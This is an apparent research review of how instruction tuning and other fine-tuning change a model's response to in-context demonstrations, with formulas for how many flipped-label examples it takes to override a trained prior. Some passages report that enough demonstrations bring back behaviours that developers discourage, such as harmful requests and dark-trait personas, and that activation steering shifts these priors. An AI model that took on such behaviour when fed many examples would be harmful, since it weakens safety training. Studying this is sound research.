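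### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of reasoning questions, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. They gave the models as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, but discarded the last tenth of the window, where many models performed worse.

Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for the behaviours that developers discourage, those in the personality tests and the set of harmful requests. The fitted posterior for these behaviours still rose as demonstrations were added, until it saturated. The discouraged behaviours eventually returned, though the tuned model needed more demonstrations to show them. Arora and colleagues took this as further evidence that real-world instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

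A fitted posterior that rises towards 1 can't show that knowledge of the task survived fine-tuning, because the law makes that rise almost inevitable. The posterior approaches 1 for any prior above zero whenever P₊ is greater than P₋, and the fitting procedure forces P₊, a task's probability for its own examples, to be the larger of the two. It would be better evidence if the tuned model's measured probabilities levelled off as high as the base model's, but the results on this are mixed. The tuned model learned better from demonstrations overall, but not on the harmful requests, and the base model's performance deteriorated in long prompts.

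Better learning on the other datasets also counts against the claim that fine-tuning merely changes the prior. If tuning improved the model's use of demonstrations on reasoning questions, it probably changed more than the prior there. The claim fits the discouraged behaviours best, but even there it depends on accepting the Bayesian law, and rival laws that don't separate a prior from knowledge fitted the data about as well.

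The comparison also covers only one pair of models. The researchers wrote the prompts for the tuned models in each model's chat template, whose markers separate the user's text from the assistant's. A base model hasn't learned to use these markers, so some of the difference between the base and tuned versions could come from the prompt format.

Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave knowledge intact because it still uses so little computation compared with pretraining. This is plausible, and their results on small models support it, but it also implies that a model could start to lose knowledge if a developer used much more computation for tuning.

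### Less weight on the prompt

Besides changing a model's prior or erasing its knowledge, fine-tuning can make the model give less weight to whatever the prompt contains. The best evidence comes from *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024), which repeatedly tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B during instruction tuning on prompts that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

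Instruction tuning at first made the models follow the prompt more often. For Llama2-7B, the share of answers that agreed with the invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then declined with further tuning, even as scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. On the quotations, the share rose from 40% to 70% before it fell, and the peak came well before the end of the first pass through the tuning data. The same rise and fall occurred across three tuning datasets and all three models. Explicitly telling the model to prioritize the prompt did not prevent the decline.

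They ruled out several simple explanations. To check whether the model had just memorised more facts, they removed the 5% of tuning examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on false claims about capitals. The decline remained. It also remained when they kept only the examples that came with a passage, about 30% of the dataset. The decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the passage.

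This suggests that the cause is training examples whose passages only repeat what the model already knows. The model can answer these correctly from the passage or from memory, and training rewards both. Early in tuning, the examples that require their passages have the largest errors and so affect the weights most, and the model learns to attend to the prompt. Once it answers those well, the redundant examples have the most influence, and the model reduces its remaining error by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

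Demonstrations with ordinary labels resemble the redundant passages, so the filtering experiment supports the earlier suspicion that tuning on such demonstrations made Flan-PaLM rely less on how a prompt pairs inputs with labels. But these tests pitted a single passage against a single remembered fact, so they don't show whether many demonstrations would make up for the lower weight on each.

The effect of later training stages seems to depend heavily on their data. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how features of a passage, such as its length or overlap with the question, affect whether a model uses it. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same sensitivities in all four models tested. DPO returned them to roughly their earlier level in one case, but strengthened the sensitivity to word overlap in Llama-3.1-8B. In that model's preference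 data, overlap was greater for preferred answers than for rejected ones (0.192 against 0.161). The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.2-1B (0.158 against 0.150). Subsequent reinforcement learning mostly preserved DPO's effects. Two instruction-tuned models may therefore use their prompts quite differently.

### Knowledge that survives but doesn't reach the answer

A model can also keep its knowledge but fail to use it. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this by hiding one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking for it back. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models from five families. Most tuned versions made more errors than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, the same tuned models made far fewer errors, and some did better than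 their base versions.

The weights were the same with and without the chat template, so the tuned models had not lost the ability to retrieve the sentence. Their attention to the user's text was lower with the template. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall was 92.1% with the template and 95.8% without it. Artificially increasing attention to the user's text raised recall with the template to 93.8%. This closed less than half of the gap, so attention is probably only part of the explanation. The result still matters for label tests because a researcher who gives demonstrations only in the chat format may mistake an effect of that format for a general change in the model.

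Other comparisons of base and tuned models also find a gap between what a model can describe and what it produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to give random answers with specified frequencies. It measured the distance between the requested and actual frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Instruction tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the base models didn't reliably match the requested frequencies either. Training the Qwen model further on large amounts of code, without instruction tuning, did not increase the distance (0.168 against 0.203 for the base model), so additional training does not always have this effect.

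The results of Sorensen and colleagues look similar when scored by probability instead of accuracy. On individuals' survey answers, instruction tuning lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only half a point, but the probability it typically gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 18% to about 1% (these are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses). For Llama-3.1-8B, that probability fell only from about 21% to 17%. The tuned Qwen model was evidently far too confident when it picked a wrong answer, which looks more like a distortion of its probabilities than a loss of knowledge about the people surveyed.

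Overconfidence alone need not make demonstrations less effective. If fine-tuning doubled all of a model's log odds, they would start twice as far from zero, but each demonstration would also shift them twice as much, so the same number of demonstrations would override the prior. A test with no demonstrations would still make the prior look much stronger.

Researchers can look for retained information more directly with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the information from a model's internal activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applied probes to public checkpoints of the OLMo models. In one model trained by reinforcement learning on code, accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the probe's accuracy showed no trend. The information may have remained in the model's activations as its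 answers got worse, although the paper cautions that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove that nothing changed.

In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning of a different OLMo model reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 in 400 tests. Failures then fell to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always weaken a model's use of its prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also found that the attention heads that retrieve labels from demonstrations in a base model still do so after instruction tuning, which makes a complete loss of that ability unlikely.

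### One-sided training and the opposing view

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of what one-sided fine-tuning removes. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then tested whether instructions could still make the models take the other.

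In theory, the kind of preference tuning that penalises departures from the base model should change only the odds. For any given prompt, the ideal result satisfies

log odds after tuning = log odds before tuning + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β = 5 and Δ = 1, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of the rewarded answer by about 148. If the same shift applied whatever else the prompt contained, contrary demonstrations that each added ln 3 to the log odds would need to number four or five more than before. On this account, even strong preference tuning would leave the other answer within reach.

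In supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training, they became progressively harder to steer towards the other side with instructions. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty was weaker. The order of these changes resembles the results with artificial text, where the prior moved first and knowledge of the other sources fell with heavier training.

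Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models couldn't identify the answer that matched the requested view, or could but wouldn't give it. They described one side and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models' ability to recognise the answer usually declined at about the same rate as their ability to adopt the view, and in most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to the models being unable to identify the answer rather than unwilling to give it.

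Low recognition scores may not mean that the models had lost the knowledge. A question counted as recognised only if the model identified the right answer for both sides, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The final Llama-3.1 models scored near zero, so they probably weren't guessing. They may have kept choosing the answer that training had favoured, whichever one the question asked for. Such a strong habit in answering multiple-choice questions could hide knowledge the models still had. In support of this, some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training.

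Dierking and colleagues also fine-tuned the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained preference when given no instruction. This quick recovery would be surprising if the earlier training had erased the underlying knowledge. But the researchers note that some of the improvement may have come from transfer between closely related tasks, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording.

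The recovery required another change to the weights. Before that, a plain instruction to take the other side had almost no effect, even though the model could apparently regain the ability with little training. In a prompt-only test, such a model would seem to have lost its knowledge. Dierking and colleagues used instructions rather than demonstrations, so their results don't show whether a long list of examples would have worked where the instruction failed.

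## The number of demonstrations as a measure of entrenchment

Counting the contrary demonstrations needed to override a trained habit would give a graded measure of its entrenchment, whereas an instruction to drop the habit either works or fails. Counting also requires no access to the model's weights. But under the crossing-point formulas, the count can rise after fine-tuning even if the prior stays the same.

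### The procedure

The measurement needs a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both receive the same flipped demonstrations in the same order, followed by the same test items. The number of demonstrations increases from zero, one at a time, to as many as fit in a prompt length that the models handle well.

Comparison with the base model is essential because a demonstrated rule can have a low prior for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits the same crossing-point formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompts, and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower log odds. Rotating three labels is a more complex rule than using them normally, so even a base model may need many demonstrations to adopt it.

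At each number of demonstrations, the researcher records the probabilities of the demonstrated label and the usual one, and checks that together they receive a reasonable share of the total probability. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models hold beliefs about coins, and interpreted a model's answer only if the permitted answers together had at least 30% of the probability. The researcher should also test the tuned model with and without its chat template, because the template can change how well the model uses the prompt.

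Testing each number of demonstrations in only one order is not enough, because the order can change the result. In Liu's experiments with eight demonstrations, seven had the same label and one had the other. Putting the differently labeled one last raised accuracy on items of its class from 0 to 100%, but putting it first had no effect. Averaging over many sequences at each count, as Bigelow and colleagues did, reduces the effect of order.

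The researcher then fits the formula log odds = b + γN^(1−α) to each model's averages and compares the crossing points and the fitted values of b, γ and α. Repeating the fit on resampled prompts gives a margin of error. Looking at the spread behind each average also helps. If half the prompts give the flipped label a probability of 1% and the other half give it 99%, the average is 50%, even though no prompt is near its own crossing point.

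### Two changes that give the same count

Suppose a base model has b = −2, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4. Its crossing point is (2/0.8)^(1/0.6), or about 5 demonstrations. After fine-tuning, its crossing point is about 21 demonstrations.

Tuning might have strengthened the prior by lowering b to −5, in which case overriding it would take (5/0.8)^(1/0.6), or about 21, demonstrations. But b could also have stayed at −2 while γ fell from 0.8 to 0.32, which would give the same number because 5/0.8 and 2/0.32 are both 6.25. The table shows the probability of the flipped label in each case.

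| Demonstrations | Base model | Tuned, with a stronger prior | Tuned, with weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 53% | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 94% | 46% | 48% |
| 40 | 100% | 91% | 72% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The two tuned models are nearly identical at 20 demonstrations but clearly different at most other counts, so reporting only the crossing point leaves out the measurements that would tell them apart.

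If γ and α are the same before and after tuning, the crossing points do reveal how much the prior changed:

b after / b before = (N* after / N* before)^(1−α)

In the example, the crossing point rises by a factor of 4.6, and 4.6^0.6 is 2.5, which matches the prior's change from −2 to −5. If γ has also changed, the right-hand side must be multiplied by γ after / γ before. This ratio is 0.4 for the model with weaker evidence, and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so its prior is unchanged.

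The two tuned models are equally entrenched for someone who only wants to know how many examples to write. The difference between them matters for claims about what fine-tuning did to the model and for predicting behavior beyond the crossing point. With 40 demonstrations, the model with the stronger prior gives the usual label 9% of the time, while the other still gives it 28% of the time.

### Telling the cases apart

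In this example, the probability with no demonstrations is enough to tell the two tuned models apart. It falls from 12% to 0.7% if the prior has become stronger and stays at 12% if only the evidence has become weaker.

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" provide a second check, because the log odds should start near zero and the curve should then depend mainly on the evidence rate. After five demonstrations, the model with the stronger prior would give the demonstrated label 89% of the time, the same as the base model, while the model with the lower evidence rate would give it 70% of the time.

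Researchers can also compare evidence without fitting a curve. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) subtracts a model's initial log odds from its log odds after each piece of evidence, so every model starts at zero, whatever its prior. In the example, ten demonstrations raise the log odds by 3.2 in the base model and in the model with the stronger prior, but by only 1.3 in the model with weaker evidence. A larger rise isn't necessarily better, since the model that moved most in that paper, Qwen3 without its thinking mode, also had the worst Brier score (the squared error of probability forecasts).

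Both checks are needed because fine-tuning could also change only the effect of demonstrations with meaningful labels, or scale up all of a model's log odds. The next table shows the pattern each change would produce on its own.

| Effect of tuning | Flipped label with no demonstrations | Crossing point | Curve for arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger prior | Less probable | Later | Unchanged |
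| Weaker evidence from all demonstrations | Unchanged | Later | Slower |
| Weaker evidence only when labels have a meaning | Unchanged | Later | Unchanged |
| All log odds doubled | Less probable | Unchanged | Faster |

Several changes at once would give a less tidy pattern. The table also assumes that the starting log odds keep their full influence once demonstrations arrive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general equation for a model that receives a suggested answer from outside:

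final log odds = (1 + a) × starting log odds + effect of the evidence

The crossing-point formulas assume that a is zero. If a were −0.4, starting log odds of −5 would count as only −3, and the model with the stronger prior would cross at 9 demonstrations instead of 21. The same reweighting may not occur in label tests, which use a list of demonstrations rather than a suggested answer. Researchers can check for it by fitting the curve without the zero-demonstration point and comparing the fitted b with the measured starting log odds.

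### What the count adds to the starting probability

The longer test is needed because the starting probability alone is not enough to measure entrenchment. In the table of probabilities, two models both start at 12%, but one crosses at 5 demonstrations and the other at 21. The starting probability can also exaggerate a change, as it would if tuning doubled all the log odds.

Li and colleagues similarly distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin. After eight more heads, a Bayesian observer who began with no preference would put the chance of another head at 83% in the first case and 58% in the second.

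They measured weight in nine open-weight chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models received evidence about a coin, either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts, and then saw new outcomes, usually 16. The weight is

w = m × a / S

where m is the number of new outcomes, a is how closely the final answer still follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how closely it follows the new one. (This a is unrelated to the one in the previous equation.)

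For an ideal observer, 64 old outcomes have a weight of 64, whether they are presented as a list or as a summary. Across the nine models, the weight was 20 to 53 for a list and 9 to 151 for a summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the prompt, the weight was 58 to 67 in both forms.

Current predictions were therefore a poor guide to how much new evidence would change them, which is a good reason to count demonstrations. But the results suggest that a count may apply only to the kind of evidence used to measure it. A model that needs 21 labelled reviews to change its answers might need a different amount of evidence if it came as a written summary. Because all nine models were chat models, the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning changes the weight of a belief.

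### Shifting the prior by steering

Bigelow and colleagues ran the best test of whether crossing points track a prior. They changed the prior in a model without changing its weights or the demonstrations. They asked models whether they would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The demonstrations gave the answers of someone with one of five personas, defined by psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning.

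Each persona had 1,000 statements. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half and "no" for the rest, so a model could not score well just by agreeing. The measure was the model's probability of giving the matching answer after 0 to 128 demonstrations.

To shift the prior, the researchers used activation steering. They computed a steering vector as the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then added it at one layer with varying strength. If steering at strength m adds am to the log odds, the crossing point becomes

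N*(m) = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the base model's values from the earlier example, steering that added 1 to the log odds would move the crossing point from 4.6 demonstrations to 1.5, and steering that subtracted 1 would move it to 9.1.

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 demonstration counts. Many of these averages were close to 1 because the models adopted the personas fairly quickly, so the researchers reweighted the data to keep this long plateau from dominating the fit.

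The correlation between predicted and observed crossing points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Models reached the crossing point after fewer demonstrations when steered towards a persona, and after more when steered away from it. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few demonstrations to match the personas, while the smaller models often needed more. The larger model may have had a weaker prior against the personas, or it may have learned more from each demonstration.

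These are strong results, but they test a fairly narrow prediction. The researchers left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted behaviour at those strengths from the rest, so the formula was fitted to the full range of demonstration counts at other strengths. They never used it to predict behaviour at 128 demonstrations from behaviour at 8. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted counts were accurate, since predictions that were always twice the observed value would have a correlation of 1.

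All the models in the study were instruction-tuned. Steering changed the prior within each model, and the fits used the same γ and α for all steering strengths. Under those conditions, the crossing point should track the prior. Fine-tuning may also change γ and α, so the experiment doesn't establish that the number of demonstrations needed to override the prior tracks the amount of fine-tuning.

Llama-3.1-8B needed more demonstrations to cross over on the narcissism persona than on the other four, and steering had less effect on it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may carry a weaker signal for narcissism, in which case the later crossover would reflect a difference in the evidence rather than the prior.

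Steering also has limits as a substitute for a trained prior. Strong steering pushed answers towards 50% even after many demonstrations, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, a steering vector could give a model the same prediction as a list of outcomes, but 16 new outcomes undid the effect in both of the 8-billion-parameter models, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. An ideal observer who had seen 64 outcomes would keep about 80% of the original effect after 16 more. A prior from steering may give way to evidence more easily than one from training, although estimating a coin's bias isn't the same as adopting a persona.

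### How far to trust the fitted numbers

A crossing point within the measured range hardly depends on the formula, because any curve that fits the data will reach 50% at about the same number of demonstrations. A fitted prior depends much more on the formula, and the ordinary power law that Arora and colleagues compared with their Bayesian law has no term for a prior.

The error measure is the typical difference between predicted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. For the small models trained on artificial text, the main laws all had errors of about 0.027 or 0.028 when fitted to the whole curve. For seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were much larger but still close to one another, ranging from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163.

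The laws differed more in extrapolation. Arora and colleagues fitted each one to the beginning of the curves from the artificial text and used it to predict the rest. The last two columns below are averages over their five model sizes.

| Law | First 5% of the curve | First 10% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
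| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 |

The simplified Bayesian law was the most accurate with 5% of the curve, but the power law was slightly more accurate with 10%. The original Bayesian law, which fits every probability separately, had the highest error with 5% of the curve, at 0.182.

Extrapolation is risky because a few early measurements give little information about how quickly the evidence from later demonstrations shrinks. Suppose a tuned model has log odds of −5 with no demonstrations and −2 after 16. Curves with α equal to 0, 0.5 and 0.75 can all fit both measurements exactly, but they cross zero at about 27, 44 and 123 demonstrations, respectively.

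Fine-tuning can make the fits less reliable. In Arora and colleagues' 16-layer model, the Bayesian law's error rose from 0.029 after the lightest supervised fine-tuning listed to 0.113 after the heaviest, and the other laws did no better. Some of that rise could come from dividing by a lower average probability, but the fits are still worst for the most heavily tuned models.

The same researchers' fits for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B show why it is hard to compare priors alone. On the three personality tests, the efficiency coefficient K was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in the tuned model. That drop alone would have multiplied the crossing point by the same factor, even with an unchanged prior. But the fitted probabilities of each task's own examples also rose, from 0.53–0.63 to at least 0.98, which could offset some or all of the effect.

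On the harmful requests, K more than doubled, while the fitted probability of the task's own examples fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Taken literally, that drop is a lower ceiling, which contradicts the conclusion that instruction tuning changed only the prior. But the law fitted these requests much worse than the personality tests, so the figure could easily be wrong.

### Curves that never cross

Some models may still favour the usual label at the largest count tested. If the curve is still rising, the crossing point is greater than that count and should be recorded as, for example, "more than 128". If the curve has flattened below 50%, there may be no crossing point, and the height of the plateau is the more useful result.

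Leaving out the tasks on which a model never crosses would bias the comparison. Suppose a base model crosses on all ten tasks, after an average of 12 demonstrations, while the tuned model crosses on only the four easiest, after an average of 7. Averaging only the tasks on which each model crosses would make the tuned model look less entrenched, even though it never crosses on the other six. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their statistical methods can handle crossing points known only to exceed some number.

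The opposite problem is that a model may already favour the demonstrated reading before it sees any demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues tested traits of this kind, such as an interest in science. In these cases b is positive, and the formula gives no crossing point because the demonstrations have no opposing prior to overcome. If a base model starts with a positive b and its tuned version doesn't, the ratio of their crossing points is undefined, but their starting log odds can still be compared.

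A curve that rises to 50% and stays there is also hard to interpret, because the model may only be guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* describes a case from its navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" reversed. With fewer than ten examples, a model fine-tuned on them and prompted without demonstrations seemed to do better than models prompted with demonstrations. It was closer to guessing, which scores higher on reversed labels than solving the puzzle and giving the usual answer. A crossing point should therefore count only if the curve continues clearly above 50%.

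### In-context calibration

Testing many demonstration counts takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to estimate the prior from a single set of demonstrations. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2024) proposes in-context calibration, which was designed to improve predictions but also produces such an estimate.

The method removes each demonstration from the prompt in turn and asks the model to label it using the others. It repeats this with the words of the removed text shuffled, which shows how the individual words affect the answer. It then averages these label probabilities and divides the model's prediction for the test item by the average. If the model tends to answer "positive" whatever the text, the division lowers the probability of "positive".

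With eight demonstrations, calibration raised the average F1 score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 0.48 to 0.60 on 27 datasets with ordinary labels, and from 0.40 to 0.49 when the labels were arbitrary numbers. (F1 combines how many items of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.) Calibration also improved the results of the instruction-tuned Llama-2 chat models with arbitrary labels. When Jang and colleagues permuted the usual labels, it outperformed the other calibration methods they tested on GPT models.

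These gains suggest that general label biases account for some of the failures with few demonstrations, and anyone measuring entrenchment should try to remove such biases first. The content of the demonstrations also matters. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-J four sets of news articles that had the same labels in the same order but covered different subjects. The average probability of "business" ranged from 25 to 34%, and was highest when all the articles related to business.

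However, the average that the method divides by does not measure the prior against a flipped rule. For example, a prompt might contain eight film reviews with flipped labels, four of praise and four of complaint. When the model labels a removed review, it might give the usual label a probability of 70% and the flipped label 30%. The probability of "positive" is then 70% for praise and 30% for complaints, which averages to 50%. The average for "negative" is also 50%, so dividing by the averages leaves the labels' relative probabilities unchanged, even though the model prefers the usual labels. The improvement with permuted labels may therefore have come from removing other biases.

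The individual predictions are more useful than their average. In this example, each one gives the flipped label log odds of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, after seven demonstrations. This provides a point on the curve without separate test items, and smaller sets of demonstrations would provide earlier points. The estimate will probably be slightly too low, because removing a review also removes one use of its flipped label, and models tend to predict labels that appear more often. It also combines the prior with the evidence from the other seven demonstrations, so it can't replace the measurement with no demonstrations.

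### Varying the amount of fine-tuning

To test directly whether the number of demonstrations measures entrenchment, researchers would fine-tune one model by increasing amounts and count the demonstrations needed to override the new prior each time. None of the studies described here does this. Goyal and colleagues tested models repeatedly during tuning but used a single contrary passage, and Dierking and colleagues used instructions.

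Arora and colleagues came closest with their small models. They plotted the probability of the correct symbol against the number of demonstrations for each amount of supervised fine-tuning, but they summarised the results as fitted priors and task probabilities rather than crossing points. They found that the prior jumped after a certain amount of tuning, so the number of demonstrations needed might barely change at first and then rise suddenly.

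The crossing point isn't proportional to the prior's strength, so the number of demonstrations needed to override the prior can rise faster and faster during fine-tuning even if the prior shifts at a constant rate. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4, lowering b from −2 to −3, −4 and −5 raises the crossing point from 4.6 to 9.1, 14.6 and 21.2 demonstrations.

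## Kinds of fine-tuning that keep demonstrations effective

Both the kind and the amount of fine-tuning affect how many demonstrations it takes to override a habit. Training on prompts without demonstrations does not reinforce the model's use of them. Training on demonstrations with ordinary labels may not reinforce it much either, because the model can often choose the right label from its meaning, without using the demonstrations. Several methods change what the training rewards, although researchers have tested only some of them with flipped labels.

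### Symbol tuning

Symbol tuning makes the demonstrations the only source of information about the task. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Flan-PaLM, which had not readily followed flipped labels in demonstrations.

The training data came from 22 public classification datasets. Each training prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per class from one dataset, with no instruction and with the labels replaced by symbols drawn at random from a pool of about 30,000. The symbols were whole numbers, strings of characters or unrelated words. The model had to give the right symbol for a further example. Because "foo" could stand for praise in one prompt and something else in the next, remembering its meaning from earlier prompts didn't help.

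The training was much shorter than instruction tuning. It took 4,000 steps, compared with 40,000, for the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and 1,000 steps, compared with 21,000, for the model with 540 billion. Most of the change came in the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

The researchers tested the models on 11 datasets that neither stage of tuning had used, with four demonstrations per class. For the flipped-label test, they used only the six two-class datasets and flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test examples, so accuracy above 50% indicates override. The table gives average accuracies for prompts without instructions. The last two columns cover all 11 datasets, on which guessing would score 42.4%.

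| Model size | Flipped labels: gain from symbol tuning | Usual labels: before and after | Arbitrary labels: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5 points | 61.6%, 54.3% | 44.2%, 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 33.7 points | 70.0%, 70.8% | 50.5%, 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 34.0 points | 77.4%, 78.8% | 58.1%, 63.6% |

Before symbol tuning, every model scored far below 50% with flipped labels. Afterwards, their average scores were at or slightly above 50%, similar to or better than base PaLM. On three datasets, the symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing. One of these involved classifying sentences as subjective or objective, a task where the prior seems weak.

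An average near 50% could also mean that a model has lost its prior. This may partly explain the result for the smallest model, whose accuracy with the usual labels fell by 7.3 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the symbols and lost some prior knowledge.

The larger models kept their accuracy with the usual labels. The largest model scored about 79% with the usual labels and 50% with flipped ones. If it had ignored the demonstrated labels, it would have scored about 21% with the flipped ones, so the labels in the prompt clearly affected its answers, even though the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

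The researchers also mixed symbol-tuning data with the original instruction data. With arbitrary labels, a mixture with only 16% symbol data gave most of the benefit. With flipped labels, accuracy kept rising as the share of symbol data increased. This is good evidence that resistance to flipped labels depends on which behavior the training reinforces, and that a small amount of corrective data may not be enough to remove it.

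### Had instruction tuning removed the ability?

None of the symbol-tuning prompts contained flipped labels, and symbol tuning took at most a tenth as many steps as instruction tuning. This quick recovery suggests that instruction tuning had left most of the ability to follow flipped labels intact. Dierking and colleagues similarly found that a few updates made their models steerable again.

But symbol tuning changes the weights, so the models could also have relearned something they had lost. It trains models to take a label's meaning from the demonstrations, which is the skill that flipped labels require, and it might teach that skill to a model that never had it.

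The recovery could also be a side effect of further training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the more a skill had improved during post-training, the more it declined after further fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. The paper concludes that further fine-tuning moves a post-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Base PaLM followed flipped labels better than Flan-PaLM did, so moving back towards PaLM would look like a recovery. The mixture experiment doesn't rule this out, because the instruction data in the mixture would have kept the model close to its instruction-tuned behaviour.

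The results with arbitrary labels suggest that symbol tuning does more than move Flan-PaLM back towards PaLM. Flan-PaLM had scored higher than PaLM on average with these labels, so moving back should have lowered its score, but symbol tuning raised it at every model size.

Adding more demonstrations would be a cleaner test because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the original Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels after a few hundred demonstrations, instruction tuning could not have removed its ability to do so. The flipped-label prompts in the symbol-tuning experiment contained only eight demonstrations.

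### Training on prompts that contain demonstrations

Symbol tuning prepares a model for tasks it has not seen. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* instead trains a model on the task it will have to do, with demonstrations in the training prompts. For each new training example, the method samples earlier examples as demonstrations and trains the model on all the answers in the prompt. The model also receives demonstrations when it is used.

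The paper compares this combination with prompting alone and fine-tuning alone, mainly on Google's Gemma-2 models. The next table gives the 27-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of problems difficult for the leading models of 2022.

| Method | 30 examples available | About 150 examples available |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 64.6% | 64.2% |
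| Fine-tuning alone | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations | 72.3% | 81.8% |

The figures for prompting alone are the best results across several demonstration counts, up to 100. More examples therefore didn't help prompting, while both kinds of fine-tuning gained about 10 points.

The flipped-label test used one of these tasks, the navigation puzzle, in which a model says whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were reversed, fine-tuning with demonstrations did better than fine-tuning without them, and both did better than prompting. With the usual answers, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 84.8% over the course of training when the prompts contained demonstrations and 65.3% when they did not. On the reversed puzzle, telling the model that all the answers were reversed considerably improved the results of both kinds of fine-tuning.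 In the tests by Kossen and colleagues, however, such instructions stopped helping prompted models once the prompts contained many demonstrations.

Adding demonstrations evidently helps a model learn a reversed rule through fine-tuning. But the reversed answers were in the training data, so the weights had adapted to them too. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained with demonstrations would be quicker to follow a new contrary rule given only in its prompt. Testing that would require fine-tuning a model on the usual answers and then giving it reversed demonstrations.

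Prompting can also fail when there is no obvious prior to override. In another task from the same paper, the model had to label each digit in a string of 20 binary digits "Even" or "Odd" according to a parity rule. With 300 demonstrations, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 got barely 2% of the strings right. Fine-tuning alone needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, and fine-tuning with demonstrations needed about 30. If accuracy stays flat after hundreds of demonstrations, the model may be unable to work out the rule from its prompt, whether or not it has a prior against that rule.

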